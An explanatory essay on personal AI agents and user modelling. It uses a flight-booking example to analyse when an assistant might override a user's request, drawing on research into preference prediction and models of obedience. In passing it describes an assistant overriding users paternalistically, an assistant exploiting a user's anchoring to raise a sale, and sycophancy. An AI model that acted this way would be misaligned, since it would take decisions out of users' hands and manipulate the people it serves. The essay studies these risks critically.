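# Can AI Assistants Serve Users' Own Goals When They Model Those Goals Better Than Users Do?

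## What does it mean to serve a user's own goals?

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks people describe in ordinary words. Early assistants had little information about a user beyond the current conversation. Newer ones store past conversations, read users' email and calendars, and can buy, book and send things. They may have enough information to predict wishes that a user has never put into words. Whether those predictions help the user depends partly on what it means to serve someone's goals. This has several possible meanings, and they can lead to different choices even when the task is buying a plane ticket.

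Suppose a woman asks her assistant for the cheapest flight to Chicago on Friday, but the assistant infers from her inbox that she would rather be comfortable. The ticket that fits her *request*, what she literally asks for at that moment, costs $89. The flight leaves at 5:50 a.m. and has a long connection, and the airline charges $60 extra for a bag. Researchers have also run experiments on this kind of conflict between a request and an inferred preference.

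Her *stated preference* is what she says she wants. In March she told the assistant that she hates changing planes, and the cheapest nonstop flight costs $124, again without a bag. Her *revealed preference* is what her choices suggest she wants. The inbox holds receipts for six earlier flights, and on every one she took a seat with extra legroom, which would cost $260 on Friday. Nothing in the inbox shows that her employer paid for all six.

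That missing fact matters because each receipt reflects her budget and some noise as well as her taste. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies the textbook model of consumer choice to AI agents. In that model, a person picks the option x with the highest utility U(x) that her budget allows, meaning that the price times the quantity, px, must not exceed her income, a. A later refinement writes utility as U(x) = V + ε, where V is the systematic part and ε covers chance and whatever an observer cannot see. Her employer's money raised her budget without changing her taste, so an agent that treats the six receipts as evidence of taste alone will get this trip wrong.

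Her *reflective preference* is what she would want after informed and unhurried thought. With the bag fees in front of her, she would see that the $89 ticket costs $149 and the $124 ticket costs $184. She would choose a third fare, $139 with a bag included, and accept a short connection because that flight lands in time for lunch with an old friend. Her *interests* are what is good for her, whether or not she now wants it. Short nights bring on her migraines, and every flight mentioned so far leaves early. A $165 flight at 2 p.m. would spare her the migraine, but she would miss the lunch. She has thought about this and would still choose the lunch.

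The five standards therefore lead to five different tickets, though some philosophers would dispute the last one. If a person's good is simply what she would want when fully informed, her interests and her reflective preference are always the same, and the $139 fare satisfies both. Someone who thinks health is good for a person whether or not she values it will still count the afternoon flight as a separate answer.

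If the assistant books anything other than the $89 ticket because of what it has inferred about her, it commits an *override*, which means acting on those inferences against her request. An override is also *paternalism* when the assistant goes against her expressed choice for her own good, and booking the afternoon flight would be a clear example. Both are easier to slip into under *delegation*, where she lets the assistant make or carry out a decision without approving each step. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that, at the agent's launch, the company's chief executive compared delegating to it with handing ambitious work to a chief of staff.

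### How an assistant builds a user model

The assistant's *user model* is whatever the woman has told it, and whatever it has stored or inferred, about her traits, wishes and circumstances. This information comes from four kinds of material.

The plainest record of a user's goals is a profile she writes herself. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, has a custom instructions field where users write what it should know and how it should respond. Hobbyists who run agents on their own machines often keep a text file for the same purpose. Mithun MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes such files, with names like soul.md, as where an agent reads its values and the list of things it must not do without asking.

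Conversation memory is the second, and it has changed quickly. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how it developed in ChatGPT. From April 2024, the system saved separate notes, mostly when a user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes became outdated, and anything not saved in them was lost. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that condenses many past chats into a running summary without anyone asking it to. A 2026 version made that process the basis of the memory system. It also revises entries as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one.

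Assistants can also draw information about a user from connected accounts. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists uploaded files and linked apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can read a summary of what the system remembers, but OpenAI warns that it is incomplete, so the system may use information about the user that the summary leaves out.

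Assistants also infer preferences that users don't state. OpenAI, for example, treats a user's remark about living near San Francisco as an implicit preference for local restaurants. In one of its demonstrations, a user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore after a work trip, without mentioning photography or seating. ChatGPT draws on earlier chats to build the plan around wildlife photography. It also steers the first dinner away from the city's crowded food halls because this user dislikes cramped seating when eating alone.

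All of this evidence is indirect. Reusens and colleagues point out that language models never observe a user's true preferences and work from proxies: the prompt, the history, past behaviour and any available demographic details. Each proxy can mislead in a different way. A model instructed to act as a person with a given profile may follow the profile inconsistently, especially if the person's tastes are unusual, or fall back on stereotypes. Other methods learn from the individual's own choices. A developer can show the model some past decisions as examples, or retrain a copy of the model for each user, which is expensive. A cheaper method called LoRe describes each person as a weighted mix of a few shared scoring functions, roughly r(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + …, so the system only has to learn the weights w for each new user. A user model is *misspecified* if it leaves out or misdescribes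 something the user cares about, as a model based on the six legroom receipts would.

### Personal agents in late 2026

A *personal agent* is an assistant with access to a user's data and accounts that acts on the user's behalf. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses email to distinguish agents from chatbots. A chatbot helps the user word an email, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the reply.

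Meta released its agent, Muse, to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. It runs on a separate computer in the cloud with its own browser, and users decide which apps it may connect to and whether it may send email or only read it. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can fill out forms, book travel and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It acts on details a user mentioned only once. In Meta's example of a dinner party, Muse turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu, and recalls the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. It checks with the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase.

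OpenAI followed three weeks later with dots. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that each dot works from its own computer and browser in the cloud. Plugins link it to over 4,000 apps, and a user can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. Voorhees's *OpenAI’s Dots* found that a new dot starts with access only to its own computer and asks for permission whenever a task needs another tool, so its access grows with use. OpenAI first offered dots on its more expensive plans, then extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes one intended use, in which a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

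Some AI assistants come from outside the big companies. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are open-source programs that anyone can run at home and connect to email, calendar, messages and files. Mithun MK met a consultant in Bengaluru who is using OpenClaw to build what he calls Pantry Brain, which scans his groceries and reminds him to eat them before they go off.

Developers say openly that they want these systems to know people well. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that everyone will have an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about." OpenAI, in *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of its launch announcement, tells users that a dot learns their preferences and way of thinking as they work with it, and that its real value shows when it delivers work before they think to ask. Zuckerberg also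 writes that people should decide for themselves what matters in their lives. That principle rules out an agent that imposes someone else's idea of the good life, but it gives no basis for choosing among the first four tickets, since each rests on something the woman asked for, said, did or would decide.

### Knowing a user and acting for her

Early accounts of these products come largely from people who liked using them. A reviewer in TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* let the agent find an important email he had missed, draft a reply, revise it with him and send it. He came away expecting such agents to change the world. A review like this can establish *apparent alignment*, which means that the assistant seems to the user to be serving their goals. *Actual alignment* means that its actions do serve those goals. The two often coincide, and answering the missed email is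 a fair sign of both.

An assistant can also please a user without serving her goals, or serve them and annoy her. If the assistant books the $260 seat and tells the woman she has earned a little comfort, she may be delighted and give it five stars, never having seen the $139 fare. If it lists the $139 fare first, she may be irritated because she asked for the cheapest, until she gets to the airport and sees what other passengers are paying for their bags. Whether either case counts as aligned also depends on the standard used. The first booking fails by her reflective preference, but it looks like excellent service by her revealed preference, if the employer is left out.

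Actual alignment depends on two separate properties. The first is accuracy, or how well the user model predicts what the person wants, chooses or needs. The second is whether the assistant acts on that model for the person's benefit, meaning that it picks the option that would be best for her if the model were right. Both matter in what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hands decisions to another (the agent) who has imperfect information and may have different objectives. Reusens and colleagues apply this framework to AI agents. An AI agent's information is imperfect because it works from proxies. Its objectives may also differ from the user's, because its developer's design choices shape how it behaves and may not match what the user would seek. More data about the user can improve the agent's information, but it doesn't change the agent's objectives.

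The flight case can fill all four combinations.

| | Acts for her benefit | Does not act for her benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate user model** | Predicts that she would take the $139 fare once she saw the bag fees, and shows her both | Predicts that she will pay $260 if she sees that seat first, and puts it first to raise the sale |
| **Inaccurate user model** | Mistakes the reimbursed seats for her own taste, and recommends the $260 seat as the best for her | Makes the same mistake, and pushes an even dearer seat that she would never buy |

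The top row shows that predicting a user accurately doesn't ensure that an assistant serves her goals. Both assistants there predicted the woman's choices correctly, but one used the prediction to find her weak spot. A good enough forecast of a person's choices has to include her mistakes, such as anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by the first price she sees. The bottom left cell shows that an assistant with almost no user model can still serve the woman well, for instance by finding the $89 fare and mentioning the bag fee.

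Developers also measure the two properties differently. OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful facts from one chat to the next, follows the preferences users have described, and stays current. The first and third criteria concern accuracy. The second comes closer to service, since a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones, but it doesn't evaluate the preference itself. None of the three measures whether the user ended up better off, and anyone testing that would first have to choose which of the five standards to apply.

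A further complication is that people's preferences shape an assistant before any particular user begins using it. Developers commonly train assistants with a *preference model*, a second model that learns from human comparisons of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward in training. The preference model predicts the preferences of the people who made the comparisons, and they usually judged the answers themselves, without seeing the results of using them.

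One known fault of assistants is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user even when this is inaccurate or against the user's interests. If the woman says she has found a bargain at $89, a sycophantic assistant congratulates her and doesn't mention the bag fee. She will probably rate that answer highly, at least until she learns about the fee on Friday.

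## Can an AI know what a person wants better than the person does?

People often misjudge what will make them happy, and they sometimes have no settled preference until someone asks for one. In either case, an assistant might be able to do better.

Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Location, Location, Location*, studied students at a university that assigns housing by lottery. The students predicted how happy they would be in each house a year later, and expected to be much happier in a sought-after house than in an unpopular one. When the year was up, students in both kinds of house were about equally happy. Because the lottery assigned the houses, happier students couldn't have picked the better ones. The students had thought hard about location and buildings, which vary a lot between houses, and too little about the people they would live with.

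In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) had 55 business students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, say whether they would pay that much for each of several products, and then name the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Later experiments found weaker effects, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the students seem to have made up their prices on the spot, partly based on an irrelevant number.

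This second kind of failing is a problem for the assistant too. If the woman booking a flight to Chicago hasn't settled what she would pay for extra legroom until a booking page shows her a price, an assistant can't know that amount in advance. At most it could predict how she would answer each way of asking, and someone would still have to decide which way of asking counts.

### How well models predict individuals

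Researchers test prediction with *digital twins*, which are language models given a large file on one real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. People don't always answer a question the same way twice, so the usual benchmark is test-retest consistency, meaning how often a person's second answer matches their first.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers held back the answers they wanted to predict and gave the rest to a model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the study), which simulated each person as a "twin". On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American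 attitudes, twins given both interview and survey material matched the person's answers 72.8% of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Twins given only demographic details matched 60.4% of the time, barely more than the 59.3% from always guessing the sample's most common answer.

The twin's score of 72.8 is about 92% of the person's own score of 79.5. This makes the twin look better than it is, because choosing the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, gets 75% by the same calculation. The twin closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency. This is still a lot to get from an interview and some surveys, especially as the interviews contained an explicit answer to only about one question in ten.

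The twins did much worse on the economic games. Their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for always predicting the average choice and 0.21 for people's own repeat choices. The extra material about each person didn't help. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show the values people express but not how those values affect their behaviour when money is at stake. An assistant that shops for its user has to predict that behaviour.

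Results from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset with more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people, look similar at first. Its basic twins reach 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the human retest figure, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). But how much of that accuracy has anything to do with the individual? Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, took apart the predictions for this dataset and three others. In their analysis, person i's answer to question j has four parts:

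yᵢⱼ = mⱼ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here m is the average answer to the question, a is the person's general tendency to answer high or low (such as a readiness to call things important), b is their stable leaning on that question (such as an unusual fondness for window seats), and e is noise that changes from one occasion to the next.

In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on 100-point scales. Some people in Twin-2K-500 had answered the same questions twice, so Ahn and colleagues could estimate that the variation around the average answers was 38.8% noise, 6.4% general tendency and 54.8% stable leanings on particular questions. The model's digital twins recovered about a tenth of those leanings, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Richer profiles and other models, including GPT-5, still left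 most of the leanings unexplained, and two models recovered less after developers trained them further on human answers.

The subject of the questions may explain much of the apparent conflict between these findings and those of Park and colleagues. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the twins in Twin-2K-500 captured individual leanings that accounted for 13.4% of the variation, compared with 0.4% on 29 questions outside that task. Park's team used the General Social Survey, which includes many questions about political and religious attitudes that a two-hour interview is likely to touch on. They also used a newer model. A twin seems to predict a person fairly well when its file contains relevant information, and otherwise to predict what the average person would say.

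None of these twins beat a person's own earlier answer, but in principle a model still could. That answer contains some noise, which a model with a good estimate of the person's stable leanings could leave out.

The data an assistant has about a user is also messier than a researcher's. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with four-way multiple-choice questions about invented users, whose tastes followed from their personality traits more neatly than real users' presumably do. When the history contained only preferences that reflected the relevant trait, models answered up to 99% of questions correctly. When the history mixed traits without labels, the best retrieval method reached 43%, compared with 25% for guessing.

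### The PRISM study

PRISM, a public dataset of people talking to chatbots in late 2023, comes closer to an assistant's everyday work. Participants used sliders to show how important it was to them that an AI's answers be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held a median of six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people on 21 models.

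They compared answers to the same message from the same person, using an equation of this form:

rating = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + adjustments for model and screen position + error

The term α accounts for whatever the answers in one conversation have in common, each x measures a feature of the text, and each β is that feature's weight in people's ratings. Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings raised the score by 1.93 points, and refusals or disclaimers lowered it by 2.14. The sliders hadn't covered any of these features.

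Chen and colleagues then checked whether people who called a quality important gave more weight to the text feature meant to measure it. On average they barely did, with an effect of 0.09 points and a standard error of 0.08. The slider ratings did reflect real preferences, but simple counts of words and phrases missed most of them. When the researchers replaced the text features with other participants' impressions of each model, the ratings clearly matched people's choices. For example, people who said they cared about creativity tended to prefer models that others found creative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also rewarded length less.

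The prediction test used people with at least four conversations. The researchers hid one conversation at a time and predicted which of two answers the person had rated higher. A pooled model, which used the same feature weights for everyone, got 65.8% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then added personal information from a dozen sources, one at a time. Written feedback from the person's other conversations produced the largest gain, 0.13 percentage points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.24). The person's record of liking particular models produced a gain of the same size, but its interval included zero. Adding the sliders lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, and adding demographics together with experience of AI lowered it by 0.55. A stronger pooled model, also without personal information, improved on the first by 1.11 points.

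Users still differ in what they want. The weight on length averaged 0.23 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so some users hardly reward length at all. But six conversations are too few to identify them. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.021. Agreement was similarly poor in simulated data with real differences between people built in.

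The 0.13 figure is therefore a finding about short records, and it comes from crowdworkers' ratings of brief answers from models that are now three years old. An assistant with years of a user's email has far more data, though most of that email doesn't show how long the assistant's answers should be.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 PRISM participants two years later and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one model on each participant's own earlier ratings and another on everyone's ratings together. Participants preferred the individually trained model's first answer in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%. After full conversations, they rated the individual version 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale. They preferred the first answer of a third model, which received a written description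 of the user in its prompt, in 17.7% of trials, compared with 22.0% for the plain model with no personal information. The third model's shorter answers account for much of that gap.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the real conversations. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own numerical ratings matched their stated favourite 68.8% of the time.

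### Predicting what patients would choose

When a patient can't express their wishes, doctors usually ask a relative or another surrogate what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates by giving both people the same hypothetical cases while the patient is still competent. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) reported in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that surrogates were right about 68% of the time in a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs. Studies listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* had a median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. These figures are low for people who may have shared a home for decades, though they don't fit the claim in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that surrogates do no better than chance.

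Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule that is based on surveys of the American public and applies the same test to every patient. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. In the cases where both could be scored, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These cases were probably easier than most, which would explain why both did better than 68%.

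The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models, trained on survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults, that predict whether someone would want resuscitation after their heart or breathing stops. One used demographic details, another used data that medical records are likely to hold, and a third added information about the person's preferences. All three predicted these choices more accurately than the participants' partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. A more ambitious proposal is to train a language model on a patient's own writing and other records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues support the idea, but wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

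Medical studies offer the best evidence that a machine can identify someone's wishes more accurately than another person can. In these studies, the other person is the patient's husband, wife or child. Every study counts the patient's own answer, given while competent, as correct, so none could have found a machine more accurate than the patient.

### Do a model's predictions agree with each other?

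An assistant that books flights has to weigh its user's comfort against the price. Some systems do this by having a language model estimate in dollars how much the user values things. Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether such estimates are consistent with one another in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026).

A model's estimates of what a person wants should at least fit a single utility function. If U(x) is what an item is worth to someone, then buying it at price p is worth U(x) − p. Suppose a model estimates that the woman would pay at most $200 for a nonstop flight and $150 for one with a connection. The nonstop costs $124 and the connecting flight $89, so she would gain $76 from one and $61 from the other. If the model is then asked how much more the nonstop could cost before she became indifferent between the two, it should answer $15. Any other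 answer means that no single utility function fits all three estimates.

Ford and colleagues wrote nine descriptions of a user's preferences, three each for flights, apartments and hotels. They put 300 such questions to each of six models, repeating each question 15 times to average out random variation. Five models were inconsistent for all nine descriptions, and the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, for four. Even the best-fitting utility function missed the average answers by about 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, the two ways of asking clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, so what the assistant booked would depend on the form of the question.

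The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether the models are less consistent than people. The keyboard bids suggest that people would also fail some versions of the test. But an inconsistent person is reporting her own wishes, while a model is estimating them. If she has a stable value for a flight and the model gives two different values for it, at least one of the model's values must be wrong.

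### The identification problem

Even a model that predicted a person's behavior perfectly could be wrong about what they want. Suppose a man tells his assistant that he wants to eat well, then orders fast food every night. He may value taste above health and plan well, in which case he is getting what he wants, despite what he says. Or he may value health but plan badly, and give in each evening because he is tired. Both explanations predict the same orders, but they call for different help. A helpful assistant would make reordering faster in the first case, and in the second would hide the app after eight o'clock or arrange a decent dinner before he gets hungry.

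Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. Call everything a person would do in every situation their policy, π. Their reward function, R, scores outcomes by how much they value them, and their planner, p, is the process that turns those values into behaviour, mistakes included. Then

p(R) = π.

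An observer can at best learn a person's policy π, and has to infer the reward function R without knowing the planner p. Behaviour alone can't determine R, because any reward function is consistent with π if the planner produces π whatever the reward.

That planner is contrived, but another is more troubling. From the true pair (p, R), we can define a new planner p′ that treats every reward the way p would treat its opposite, so that p′(R) = p(−R). Then p′(−R) = p(R) = π. The pair (p′, −R) describes someone who wants the opposite of what the man wants and is hopeless at getting it, yet it predicts every order he will place. NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, published a peer review that singles out this case.

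Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help, because adding a minus sign makes a description hardly any longer. The true account may also be much longer than "He wants whatever he does, and does it perfectly", since human planning is full of quirks that take many words to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a reasonable preference for simplicity can't separate the true pair from others that lead to high regret. Regret is the value a person loses, measured by their true reward function, when someone acts on the wrong one.

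More data of the same kind won't help either. By Bayes' rule, the relative probability of two accounts A and B after seeing some data is

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If both accounts make the same predictions, the bracketed ratio that contains the data is always 1, and the odds never change. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post that discusses the paper, makes the same point about two physical theories with identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory and get the same forecasts, but an assistant has to choose between hiding the app and speeding up the order, so it matters which account is right.

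Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. One might assume, for instance, that regret is a sign of a mistake, or that people judge their interests better when rested than when hungry. Other evidence can then narrow the options. Suppose the assistant invites the man to order the whole week's dinners on Sunday afternoon, and he picks salads. That counts against the simplest version of the account on which he just likes burgers more. But someone could revise that account to say that he values health on Sundays and taste on weeknights, and it would fit all the orders again. To reject the revised account, one has to judge that Sunday's order is the better guide to what he wants, and the orders alone don't establish that. The assistant could also ask him, but it would have to interpret his answer too, like any other behaviour.

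Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan (2019) tried to infer how agents plan from their behavior in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. In one version, a program learned how simulated agents planned in tasks whose rewards it had been given, then used this to infer rewards in new tasks. The results were mixed. The approach also assumes that an agent plans in much the same way in both sets of tasks.

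In practice, the man who secretly wants the opposite of everything is little cause for concern, because almost everyone accepts assumptions that rule him out. The fast-food case is harder because sensible people disagree about which assumption to make. Data from another thousand orders would help the assistant predict what the user will have for dinner, but it would not resolve that disagreement.

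### What would count as knowing better?

Most studies of prediction score a model against what people went on to choose, answer or rate. These outcomes are easy to record, and a company can check millions of them, but they include people's mistakes. An assistant can correctly predict that the man will choose another burger under either account of his values, so its accuracy doesn't show which account is right. An agent can also make its own predictions come true by narrowing the options he sees.

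Another standard is later endorsement, or asking people afterwards whether the assistant got it right. This is easier when their views are stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of good AI behaviour from two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. End-of-life wishes seem less stable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed theirs in ways that were hard to predict. Earp and colleagues add that patients who recover may not give the answer they would have given before they fell ill, so even their approval can't fully confirm the prediction.

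The remaining standard is well-being, or how the person's life goes. People's own forecasts look weakest here, and outside information can help most. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson, 2009) describes a small experiment in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group's forecasts were off by about half as much as the first group's. An assistant with reports from thousands of earlier travellers might similarly predict how much its user would enjoy a flight or a hotel, without knowing the user especially well. But the digital-twin and PRISM studies recorded answers, choices and ratings, not how people's lives went afterwards. A twin could score highly on all of these and still make the same mistake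 about the housing lottery that the students did.

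## When should an assistant depart from what the user asked?

Sometimes a user's request doesn't fit the assistant's user model, as when the woman flying to Chicago asks for the cheapest ticket. The assistant then has to judge whether it's more likely that the user model is wrong about her or that she has asked for something she doesn't really want. Researchers have treated this as a problem in probability, where the answer depends on how reliable the user is and whether the assistant's confidence in its user model is justified.

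### Assistants with hidden goals

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives an early general version of the problem. In its model, a user has one goal from a known list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees everything the user does but can't see the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. The assistant shares the user's reward, so it should choose the actions that give her the highest average reward across the goals she might have.

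Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best strategy is PSPACE-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. They therefore also studied an easier version, in which the assistant offers shortcuts that the user can freely ignore. Choosing shortcuts by looking only one step ahead works nearly as well there as knowing the user's goal. Assistants of this general kind greatly reduced people's work in two computer games.

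The easier version can't represent an override, because a wrong override leaves the user worse off. Later models, called assistance games, still hide the user's goal from the assistant, but they also treat the user as a player who may choose her actions partly to inform the assistant. Developers don't build today's commercial assistants by solving these games. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which works on solving them at larger scale, argues that assistance games could remove the incentives to deceive that training on human feedback creates.

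### What obedience costs

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modelled an assistant that receives requests, which they call orders, and may decline to follow them. Each option a has measurable features φ(a), such as price and legroom. The user cares about each feature to some degree, and these weights, θ, are the hidden part of the model. An option's reward is the weighted sum

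R(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

The user knows her weights but sometimes orders the wrong thing. Milli and colleagues assume that she is *noisily rational*, so that her chance of ordering option a is

P(order a) ∝ exp(R(a) / β).

The number β measures how error-prone she is. When β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best option, and when it is very large, she orders at random. In between, the worse an option is for her, the less often she orders it. The assistant uses each order to update its beliefs about her weights by Bayes' rule, and then chooses an option itself.

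Two quantities describe the result. *Obedience* is the probability that the assistant does what she ordered:

O = P(assistant's choice = order).

*Autonomy advantage* is the reward she can expect to gain, compared with an assistant that simply follows the order:

Δ = E[R(assistant's choice) − R(order)].

An assistant that always obeys has O = 1 and Δ = 0. An assistant can improve on its user's orders only by sometimes disobeying them.

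If its model is right, an assistant can ensure that Δ is never negative. It averages all the weights she might have, counting each set by its probability given her orders so far, to get the posterior mean. It then picks the option that scores best on these average weights. Because reward is a weighted sum, this option also has the highest expected reward. Her order is one of the options compared, so the assistant's choice has an expected reward at least as high as the order's. The guarantee applies only on average, and the assistant may still choose badly on a particular day.

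If the user is perfectly rational, the assistant should always obey her. Her order rules out any weights under which another option would have been better, so the option she ordered is the best choice under all the weights that remain.

If the user sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant can still learn her weights over a long series of orders, provided that it gave the true weights some chance at the start. Eventually it can recognise a mistaken order, and obeying that order would leave her worse off. Permanent obedience is therefore optimal only if she is rational. This half of the proof depends on the series being long, because in a single decision, obeying a fallible user can still be the best choice.

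An error-prone user has more to gain from an assistant that disobeys, but the gain comes later because her orders carry less information about her preference weights, so the assistant learns them more slowly.

### A worked override

Suppose there are only two tickets, the $89 one and the $260 one with extra legroom. Before the woman says anything, the assistant is 90% sure that she prefers comfort. She then orders the cheap ticket. 80% of the time, users order the ticket they really prefer.

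Imagine 100 users with her profile. Ninety prefer comfort, and 18 of them order the cheap ticket by mistake. Ten prefer the lower price, and eight of them order the cheap ticket. In probabilities,

P(comfort | cheap order) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the assistant should override her and book the $260 seat. With these numbers it would book that seat whatever she said, since an order for comfort would be further evidence that the seat is right for her. It would choose correctly for 90 users in 100, while an obedient assistant would choose correctly for 80. The autonomy advantage is therefore 10% of the stakes, where the stakes are how much better the right ticket is for the user than the wrong one.

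But suppose the 90% came from the six legroom receipts, and the assistant didn't know that her employer had paid. If the right figure was 50%, then out of 100 users, 50 prefer comfort, and 10 of those order the cheap ticket by mistake. Of the other 50, 40 order it because they want it. So only 10 of the 50 users who order the cheap ticket prefer comfort, and overriding her order would be right 20% of the time.

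Across all orders, the assistant that always books comfort is now right for only 50 users in 100, compared with 80 for the obedient one. Its advantage of 10 percentage points has become a disadvantage of 30. The assistant's own calculation still gives 69%, so it can't detect the change from that figure.

If the assistant starts out 50% confident, its best policy is to follow every order, even though users get one in five wrong. In a single decision where the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, it should override the user only if its confidence before the order was higher than the user's accuracy. An assistant that was 90% sure of a different choice should override a user who is right 80% of the time, but obey one who is right 95% of the time. It has to estimate both numbers, and a mistake in either can reverse the decision.

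The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. In the original example, the odds that she prefers comfort are 18 to 8, so overriding her request stops being worthwhile if a wrong override harms her more than 2.25 times as much as a right one helps her. Someone who wanted the $89 ticket and finds a $260 charge on her card might well judge the harm to be greater than that.

She could also repeat the order. If her mistakes were independent, a second request for the cheap ticket would lower the probability of comfort from 69% to 36%, and the assistant would obey. But people often make the same mistake twice for the same reason. If she ordered the $89 ticket because she hadn't noticed the bag fee, repeating the order gives the assistant very little new information.

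The assistant could ask her instead. At 69%, an override has a 31% chance of being wrong. If the right ticket is worth $50 more to her than the wrong one, a question that settles the matter is worth up to 31% of that $50, or about $15. The assistant should be willing to ask as long as she would pay less than that to avoid the interruption.

This calculation also depends on the user model. If the assistant should have started out 50% sure that the user wanted comfort, an override would be wrong four times in five, so asking first is actually worth 80% of the stakes. An assistant that started out 99% sure would estimate that value at only about 4%. Overconfidence therefore makes an assistant both more likely to override and less likely to ask first.

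### When the user model is wrong

Milli and colleagues simulated assistants whose models included the wrong features. In each round the assistant chose among ten options with randomly generated features. It estimated the user's weights by maximum likelihood, looking for the weights that made her orders so far most probable.

When the model was missing features she cared about, the assistant obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. If the model instead contained extra features she didn't care about, the assistant obeyed more than it would have with the correct model. It still did better than an always-obedient assistant, and given enough orders it would gain as much as if it had started with the right features.

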